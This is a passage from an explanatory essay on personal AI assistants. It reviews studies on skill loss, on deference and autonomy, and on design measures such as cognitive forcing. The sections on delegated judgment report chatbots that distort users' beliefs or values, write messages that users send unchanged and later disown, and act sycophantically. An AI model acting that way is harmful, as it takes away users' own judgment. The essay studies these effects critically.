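| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
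| *Comparison group, which had no AI* | – | 77% | 7% |

People who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, well above the 77% in the comparison group. An unused chatbot can't have made them better at fractions, so more capable or more motivated people must have chosen to ignore it. The same kind of self-selection could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, so that gap doesn't prove that only answers do harm. However, all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy pretest problems.

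Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after they lost access to the AI, so the effect may have worn off within hours. The participants also had little reason to care about fractions. Ruth cares a great deal about Denver, so she would probably not give up on the comparison so easily, though she might well give up on something that matters less to her, such as a complaint to her phone company.

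### Learning something new with AI

Students who use AI for practice may never acquire the skill they are practicing. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some students practiced math with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and others with a tutor version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. The sessions covered about 15% of the math curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

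During practice, students with the ordinary AI interface scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the AI tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary interface scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI.

The tutor largely prevented the harm and is usually cited as the study's success. Students who used it more than doubled their practice grades, but they did no better on the exam than students who had practiced alone. A school that judged either tool by practice grades would have badly overestimated what its students had learned.

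Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers, most of whom had been programming for at least four years, two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the gap as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

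The AI group was not significantly faster either. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
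|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

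These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the scores may partly reflect who was curious about Trio. Still, the programmers in the top row let the AI write their code, as did those who scored 39%. If the difference is real, whether people try to understand the AI's work afterwards matters more than whether the AI does the work.

The participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, and trying to understand the work was not part of the job. People also tend to use assistants at work to finish quickly. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents, because writing a question at least makes people think about the task. With a personal assistant that starts work unasked, users don't even have to write a question.

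### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Researchers can study the loss of a skill only in people who already had it. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

Near the end of 2021, four clinics in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4%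 of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Although the clinics chose at random when to turn the AI on, the before-and-after comparison is observational. All the clinics introduced AI within three weeks of one another, and no group of doctors went without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

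The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. The doctors may have become less attentive in general. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier, in which case AI may have had little to do with the drop.

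A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma). Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.

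| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

When adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after using AI were detectably different from its results before. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they did not clearly keep the gain.

This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also did not help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

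Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The drop in Poland could therefore disappear if the doctors stopped using AI entirely. If so, the Polish doctors were paying less attention on days without AI rather than losing a skill, but this would still affect the patients they saw on those days. Users of personal assistants are more like the Polish doctors. Ruth doesn't plan to give up her assistant, but sometimes it will be down, or she will have to decide something during a phone call.

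A third group of researchers followed doctors in Japan for three years. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they report that the doctors' detection without AI held up "without evidence of deskilling", and that the doctors who found the most adenomas kept their improved performance. The researchers urge caution, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

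### When people keep what they gained

Some people have more skill or knowledge after using AI than they would have had without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, and about 70% of that group did. Every student then took a test and, a week later, took another and wrote a new essay, all without AI.

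Students without access to AI scored 56.3% on the immediate test, and those with access scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, students who had not had AI scored 50.0%, and the gap was 3.9 points. Students who had used AI the week before also wrote better unaided essays, by 0.24 standard deviations.

So far, these results are almost the opposite of what Bastani and colleagues found with an ordinary chatbot. One likely reason is that the American students used AI differently. They most often asked it to explain concepts, and only 9% of users mainly had it do the work for them. Those students, probably fewer than ten, handed in better essays on the day but not a week later. The American students also knew that they were there to learn, that tests would follow and that their performance affected their pay. The tests mostly measured knowledge of a topic, which a good explanation can supply,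 whereas solving equations takes practice.

Results from workplaces are mixed. Contractor and Reyes report that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that customer support agents learned from an AI assistant. Cruces and colleagues found that adults with less education kept some of their improvement when they did a follow-up task without AI. Autor and colleagues found that using a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

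In other studies, people neither lost nor gained skill. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which AI helped people write better emails and performance reviews, but their next piece of unaided writing was no better. They also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did better at data science with AI but could not keep this up without it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. This need not be a problem for people who don't want to become data scientists.

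AI can also teach by example. Preliminary work by Lira and colleagues suggests that people can become better writers by imitating AI's text, even though they put in less effort than people who practice without it. A support agent who sees hundreds of good replies may learn in a similar way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though it covered only six doctors and relied on existing records. If such results hold up, Ruth could learn something about writing from her assistant's drafts, provided she reads them closely instead of just sending them.

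### Specific skills and basic abilities

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, makes a careful case against general alarm. It distinguishes skills, which people learn for particular tasks such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory, which support all kinds of tasks. It concludes that people who rely entirely on AI for a skill will probably fail to learn it or gradually lose it, but that their basic abilities may be less affected.

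The claim about skills follows from more than a century of research on learning, which shows that people acquire skills through practice and need practice to keep them. The claim about basic abilities rests on an indirect argument. Programs that train working memory and similar abilities improve performance on the training tasks but little else. The argument is that if psychologists have tried for years and failed to raise these abilities much, a chatbot is unlikely to lower them much.

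This is plausible but not conclusive, because an ability that is hard to improve can still be easy to lose, as with hearing. Cash and colleagues also mention schooling as an exception, since it seems to raise basic abilities modestly. If years of demanding mental work can raise them, years of avoiding it might lower them, particularly in children. The review leaves open what happens after years of use or when people start young.

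A general loss of persistence would be worse than losing almost any single skill, because people need persistence to learn everything else. But Liu and colleagues measured skipping only on the same kind of task that the AI had helped with. They did not test whether people who got help with fractions also gave up sooner on a reading question or a difficult conversation. Their results are good evidence that people try less hard at a task right after losing help with it, but much weaker evidence that AI makes people less persistent in general.

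### What a personal assistant leaves unpracticed

These studies took away help with one task, usually one that schools or employers teach and measure, and none of them tested a personal assistant. Ruth's assistant also takes over many small tasks that nobody grades. It decides what she should do first, splits a move to Denver into steps, keeps track of what she promised her brother, flags a missing invoice and drafts a difficult letter. If practice maintains skills, the skills used in these small tasks are the most at risk, but the effect of assistants on them is largely untested.

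Planning may be especially vulnerable because people learn it from their own mistakes. Someone who allows one day for packing and needs three will allow more time for the next move. If an assistant makes the plan and moves the appointments without telling the user when packing runs late, the move goes more smoothly, but the user may never notice that the estimate was wrong.

Someone who has an assistant write first drafts of her letters but edits each one would keep some of her writing skill, because she still practices choosing words and spotting weak sentences. She gets less practice at starting from nothing and deciding what to say and in what order. The closest test of this is the unaided essays in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. Students who had used AI wrote better ones, but they had used it for essay writing only once, for half an hour, and most had not let it write the essay for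 them.

Loss of skill may not always be worth worrying about. Most people compare job offers only every few years, so they would be rusty with or without an assistant. Many were never good at planning and missed deadlines because of it. If an assistant plans better than they do, there seems little reason to ask them to keep practicing to preserve a skill they never had.

Trials that last for months could help settle this, but there are few of them and most involve students. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess course that compared two AI coaches, one of which also gave advice on request. Both groups had AI, so the course cannot show how players would have developed without it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of use. But a university course is short compared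 with the years that people may spend with one assistant.

The youngest users will be the hardest to study. A fifteen-year-old who gets a personal assistant has probably never planned a move or written a difficult letter, so testing her at fifteen and again at twenty would show no decline, and she might even improve. To find out what she had missed, researchers would have to compare her with people of the same age who had grown up without an assistant, and there may not be many of them.

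## When relying on an assistant takes away a person's own judgment

Ruth could keep every skill she has and still let her assistant weigh Denver against Pittsburgh for her. One common charge against assistants, as Danaher (2018) notes in *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants*, is that they rob people of their freedom and autonomy. The charge is easier to test as an argument:

1. People govern their own lives only if their important decisions come from their own weighing of reasons.
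2. Assistants with personal context increasingly do that weighing for them.
3. Users seldom re-examine the result.
4. Therefore, people who rely on such assistants govern less of their own lives.

### Deferring for one's own reasons

Autonomy means governing oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy often require a person to be competent, which includes being able to reason, and authentic, which means acting on desires and values that are in some sense her own. A person can lack autonomy in one matter, as an addicted smoker does, and still be autonomous in general. So if the argument is right, Ruth would still be an autonomous adult but would govern less of one part of her life.

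Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision someone's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes four kinds of account. If Ruth accepts a job in Denver because her assistant recommends it, these accounts differ on whether the decision is her own.

| Account | A person governs herself when | Whether accepting is Ruth's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coherentist | Her motives fit her own point of view, such as her values or long-term plans | Yes, if moving fits what she values, wherever the idea came from |
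| Reasons-responsive | Her motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against | Yes, if good reasons to stay would have moved her |
| Responsive to reasoning | She can examine her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and change them | Yes, if she could still question the recommendation |
| Incompatibilist | Causes beyond her control do not determine what she does | It depends on whether such causes determined her choice, with or without an assistant |

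None of these accounts clearly requires people to do all the weighing themselves, so the argument's opening premise is too strict as stated. Ruth's father, for example, cannot judge the risks of his operation and follows his surgeon's advice. The decision is still his, because he has judged that he should follow it.

Some people who defer do seem to give up self-government. Jackson, in the philosophy journal *Aporia*, describes the philosopher Andrea Westlund's distinction between people who defer for reasons of their own and people who show "self-abnegating deference", deferring even when they deliberate about what their reasons are. If Ruth's father were asked why he agreed to the operation, he might say that the pain is getting worse and the surgeon has done hundreds of them. A self-abnegating patient could only refer the question to the surgeon.

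*Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's view, argues that being able to answer for a choice may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances. For example, an employee whose firm makes her follow an assistant's schedule might be able to justify every hour of it and still have little control over her day.

People have more reason to defer to AI as it improves. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. If Ruth wants to know how likely the Denver firm is to lay people off within two years, she would be sensible to prefer a good AI forecast to her own guess. But the forecast doesn't determine how much weight she should give that risk compared with living near her father. An assistant may one day predict fairly well whether she would be happier in Denver,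 but she would still have to decide whether her own happiness matters most while he is ill.

People also don't value making every decision themselves for its own sake. *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses using AI to enhance human thinking, argues that it is implausible to criticize someone for leaving most investment decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, but it considers this defense less persuasive for some kinds of outsourcing. A more defensible premise is that when an important decision depends on what matters to a person, they should weigh the reasons themselves, or at least have their own reasons for delegating it.

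### An assistant that always picks what the user would have picked

Suppose Ruth, on her own, would think about a job offer in Denver for two weeks and then accept it, with a start date after her father's operation. Her assistant correctly predicts this and sends the same reply on the first day. She gets the job she would have chosen, on the same terms, without spending two weeks deciding, so it is hard to say what she has lost.

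She has lost nothing by relying on the assistant for most choices, such as which printer ink to buy. But if she had spent two weeks thinking about moving to Denver, she might have talked to her father, found out how much she minds leaving him, and been able to explain the move to her brother. If she is lonely in February, she would also remember why she thought the move was worth it.

There may be no fact about what Ruth would have picked, since her choice could depend on whether she happened to talk to her father or the recruiter first. A real assistant also has to predict from records of the past. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy points out that people can govern themselves while abandoning their plans or acting out of character. Those are the choices an assistant is most likely to get wrong, and Ruth could not check its prediction without doing the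 thinking herself.

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, discuss a more realistic standard, under which an assistant should act as its user expects. They take this to mean that users should recognize its actions as something they "would or could have done themselves". *Could* is a much looser standard than *would*. Ruth could have accepted the offer, declined it or asked for more money, so an assistant that does only what she could have done can still make the decision for her without surprising her.

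An assistant can also reach the user's preferred decision for reasons she rejects. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want advice that matches their decision, their values or both in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the decision that the participant's values favored and argued from those values. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third argued from the participant's values to the opposite decision.

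When participants chose which adviser to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one who started from what they cared about and about 30% to each of the others. This preference is modest, and the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decisions participants favored instead of asking them what they would do. Still, it suggests that many people would rather have this kind of adviser than one who agrees with their conclusion.

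Participants then considered using the advisers for new tasks. Their preferences shifted toward the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons, though no adviser was a consistent favorite. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser and 38% of choices about letting one act. The tasks were hypothetical, but people evidently treat taking advice differently from handing over the decision.

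### A secretary with the same access

Suppose Ruth has a trusted human secretary who can read all her mail, notes and calendar entries. Executives have had such help for generations, and few people think those executives no longer run their own lives. So neither having access to someone's personal information nor drafting their letters can be enough to take away their judgment. If an AI assistant is worse for Ruth's judgment, it must differ from the secretary in some way that matters.

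Schiller and colleagues point out that a human assistant has her own position and context, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to those of its user. Ruth's secretary might mention that her sister moved to Denver and hated it, and Ruth could treat this as the view of someone with a different life. But the secretary may also want Ruth to stay in Pittsburgh because her own job depends on it. An AI assistant has no job to lose, but the company behind it has interests that Ruth may find harder to spot.

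A secretary would also probably have forgotten what Ruth said two years ago about managing people, or would remember that she was having an awful month at the time. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that forgetting on both sides helps people forgive each other and change. If only one side remembers everything, it becomes the authority on their shared past. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it with an experiment. They expect the problem to be smaller when users can see and delete what the system has stored, which Ruth could never do with a secretary's memory.

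The biggest difference is probably that Ruth can hand over more to an AI assistant than to a secretary. She can ask the assistant anything, even at midnight, whereas a secretary goes home at six and might find it odd if Ruth asked whether to forgive her brother. Ruth could therefore end up consulting the assistant about everything without ever deciding to. It would take evidence to establish whether people do this.

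### Delegated judgment in 1.5 million conversations

Chatbots sometimes decline to make decisions for people. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how models respond when users ask them to make an important life decision and say they will act on the answer. In early trials, the models consistently declined, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. But an assistant can weigh most of the considerations for a user without stating a decision.

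*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their values, or their actions do not fit those values.

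One example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or it might write a public comment for her that does not express her view.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer still. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. These rates are rough because the AI that rated the conversations could often have confused mild cases with moderate ones. More than 95% of its ratings were within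 one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

The cases in which people delegated actions most closely resemble what personal assistants do. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users seemed to send the messages unchanged, then returned for the next instruction. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

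Part of the argument is that assistants *increasingly* weigh decisions for people. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why. Models may have changed, users may have become more open about their problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

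Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to take away their own judgment. This fits the idea that people seldom re-examine what an assistant tells them, but some users may have received good help. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

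### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and they use the example of a doctor to explain how this differs from actual harm. Doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health, so they could easily override what a patient wants, but whether they do depends on how they act. Similarly, if Ruth had an assistant make several personal decisions and write the letters that carry them out, that would create potential for harm even if every letter said just what she meant.

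Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see their situation accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. The researchers found no cases of actual harm to value judgments. They think the figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to the chat to say so. The figures could also include false positives, because a user whose message led to a painful rejection might disown it afterwards, even if it was sincere when she sent it.

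Distorted values are especially hard to detect. Suppose Ruth cares less about living near her father after a month of talking to her assistant. She may have changed her mind for good reasons, or the assistant may have gradually made her care less without good reason. She might describe the change the same way in either case.

### What one conversation cannot show

Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who asked for help with a message had also asked about her job, her diet and her brother that week. Asking once for help with what to say is unremarkable, but someone who asks a hundred times may no longer trust herself to write to people she loves.

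In *Tailored to you*, a longer study from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier sessions, or one with a profile based on a survey.

Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, find it more useful and be slightly more willing to take its advice. Personalization had little effect on most of these changes. After the first session, people with either personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice than those with the ordinary one. The chatbot with summaries had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off.

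By the end of the study, people who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with summaries were less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot had a survey profile were as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. The study had no group without a chatbot, so taking part may itself have caused some of these changes. If the loss of comfort is real, it matters for the premise about re-examination, because friends often make us reconsider.

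### Whether people follow the advice

A transcript also usually ends before the user acts, so the UK AI Security Institute contacted people again two to three weeks after they received advice. In its trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies.

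Of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The share who followed the advice was 77.7% when the chatbot had personal information about the user and 73.6% when it did not. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

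Despite these figures, people may still have been thinking for themselves. They had weeks to consider the advice, and most of it was probably sensible. A filter also removed harmful suggestions, though the model rarely made any. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so they weren't just using the chatbot to confirm existing plans. Some may have exaggerated how much of the advice they followed. No group received advice from a human, so the trial can't show whether people defer more to AI than to a friend.

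Following the advice did not lead to any clear benefit over talking about hobbies. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation and about the same at the follow-up. Among those who discussed a problem, well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher if the chatbot had personal information, but no higher than in the control group. One conversation with a 2024 model is a weak test of what a current assistant could do over a year. But anyone who defers to an assistant because they expect it to improve their life needs evidence that it does, and this trial found none.

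The evidence that people readily accept AI advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail to re-examine it. The stock-ranking experiment suggested that an AI can become more influential without seeming more trustworthy, so people may also have trouble knowing when to re-examine its advice.

### When reliance displaces judgment

People who let an assistant do much of the weighing, and rarely re-examine it, do not necessarily govern less of their lives than they would without one. Without an assistant, Ruth might have answered Denver at eleven at night on the last day, exhausted, or done whatever her brother told her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy lists fatigue, anxiety and depression among the things that can undermine self-government. An assistant that reminded her a week earlier and set out what she had said she wanted could leave her with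 more control. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that models which know a user's values might distort those values less.

Relying on the assistant takes away Ruth's judgment when an important decision depends on what matters to her, the assistant decides what that is, and she has no reason of her own for letting it. This can happen even when she has the final say. Yang argues that making the final choice to use an AI-written text does not necessarily give a person control over the action. If Ruth approves a finished acceptance letter because it is there and reads well, she has made the final decision about Denver but has hardly thought about it.

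Relying on an assistant serves a person's judgment when the assistant tells her something she did not know, raises an objection she had missed, or carries out what she has decided. It can also do so when the assistant makes the whole decision. For example, she might let it choose her flights because it finds good ones and she doesn't care which airline she takes, but go back to choosing them herself if it started booking 5 a.m. departures.

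She could check which kind of reliance hers is by asking herself what would have made her stay instead of moving to Denver. If she weighed the decision herself, she can probably name something, such as a worse prognosis for her father or a firm offer to lead the inspection team. Asking why she is moving would tell her less, because she might give a good answer just by repeating the assistant's reasons, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did with their AI agent's.

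## Design measures that keep judgment and skill with the user

Before Ruth reads her assistant's advice on Denver, she could ask herself what would make her stay in Pittsburgh. She probably won't on a busy morning, but a designer could have the assistant ask her and hold back its advice until she answers. Researchers have tested this idea and many others, mostly with ordinary chatbots or simulated advisers.

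### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing designs get people to think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed people photos of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right on 75% of the questions.

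The researchers compared ordinary designs, which showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, with three forcing designs. In the first, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covered 199 people.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
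|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's wrong suggestions, but they did not improve accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and about 72% with the ordinary ones, so people using the forcing designs may have rejected some good suggestions too. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so there is no evidence that answering first is better than having to wait.

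The benefit depended partly on how much people enjoy thinking hard, which the researchers measured with a short questionnaire and used to split the sample in half. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves find the ingredient, but only the half who enjoy thinking more got detectably better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. That half liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the other half had no clear preference.

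Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies of a gentler measure, explaining the AI's answer, which reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. That is a good reason for Ruth's assistant to link each line of its mail summary to its source message.

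### Two judgments and a tiebreaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping human and AI judgments apart. One person and the AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen any AI advice breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this by recombining more than 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who decided after receiving the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

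Suppose that each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. The method is then right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 − *h*)

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the three terms are 0.560, 0.098 and 0.168, so the method is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either alone.

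The advantage over the AI disappears as the AI improves. Rearranging the formula shows that the method beats the AI alone only when

*a* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the method would be right only about 89% of the time. Companies might still use it because they want a person to be accountable for each decision, but it would be less accurate than the AI alone and take more staff time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper, also simulates cases in which the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the first person, but the two people's mistakes differ. In those cases, the method never beats both the AI alone and a majority vote among people.

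The method's gains come from cases where the AI is right. When correct AI advice contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the people it advised did better, keeping their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

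This looks very different from the puzzle experiments, in which people accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers. One likely reason is that people hold on to a view they have already formed. If so, answering first protects people from the AI's wrong answers partly by making them more stubborn, which hurts them when the AI is right.

Stubbornness would hurt Ruth more on some questions than on others. If she guesses what the Denver salary is worth after tax and the assistant calculates a different figure, she should probably trust the calculation or redo the sum. But whether to leave her father depends on what matters to her, and there it helps her to have her own view before she hears another. A tiebreaker would also make sense only for the tax question, since few people would want to decide whether to move by majority vote.

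### Questions and counterarguments

An assistant can also ask users questions about its own work. Many AI tools now present a plan before they carry out a task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people catch mistakes. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

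People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered "what if" questions. But neither group differed detectably from people who got no questions, so the experiment does not show that the questions helped. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the group that considered them accepted faulty drafts most often.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, found the opposite: the assumptions group judged drafts less accurately than the group without questions. The result for planted errors also reversed, with people judging more accurately on tasks that contained them, rather than less accurately as in the unadjusted figures. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in that model. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for either kind of question.

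These questions accompanied a finished draft that participants could accept as it was. An assistant could instead ask questions and recommend nothing. It might ask Ruth what she would miss most about Pittsburgh, or what she would need to hear from her current employer to stay. She would then have to supply the reasons herself.

The assistant could also argue against whatever the user is leaning toward. This would counter sycophancy, but it can also sway the user's decision. In Yang's experiment with the startup investment, far fewer people sent their cancellation letter when the assistant challenged the decision than when it simply wrote the letter. Some of those who held back may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, and some may just have given in. An assistant that always objects would also make it harder for people to act on decisions they have already thought through.

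### Practice without help

An AI tutor that gave Turkish students hints instead of solutions largely prevented the harm that an ordinary chatbot did to their exam results. AI companies now offer something similar to everyone. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks guiding questions and leads students through a problem step by step. A serious weakness is that students can turn it off at any time, and those close to a deadline have the most reason to do so.

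Hints suit people who want to learn, but most of what a personal assistant does is work that users just want done, such as paying an invoice. For skills that people already have and want to keep, aviation offers a better model. Pilots fly mostly on autopilot but have to be able to take over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Thirty years earlier, Bainbridge had proposed that factory operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice in a simulator if managers dismissed the idea.

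Ruth could do the same with skills she wants to keep. Once or twice a year, for example, she could compare two financial options in her own spreadsheet before looking at the assistant's version. This would take her an evening and show her whether she can still do it. She could also use any differences between the two versions to get some idea of how often the assistant is wrong.

The case for having assistants remind users to practice their skills rests mostly on an analogy with pilots. Airlines can require pilots to practice and test them in simulators, but nobody will require Ruth to practice, and she can easily dismiss a reminder from her assistant. It is also unclear how much practice she would need to keep a skill. The skills most worth practicing are probably those she uses to check the assistant's work.

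### Changing what memory does

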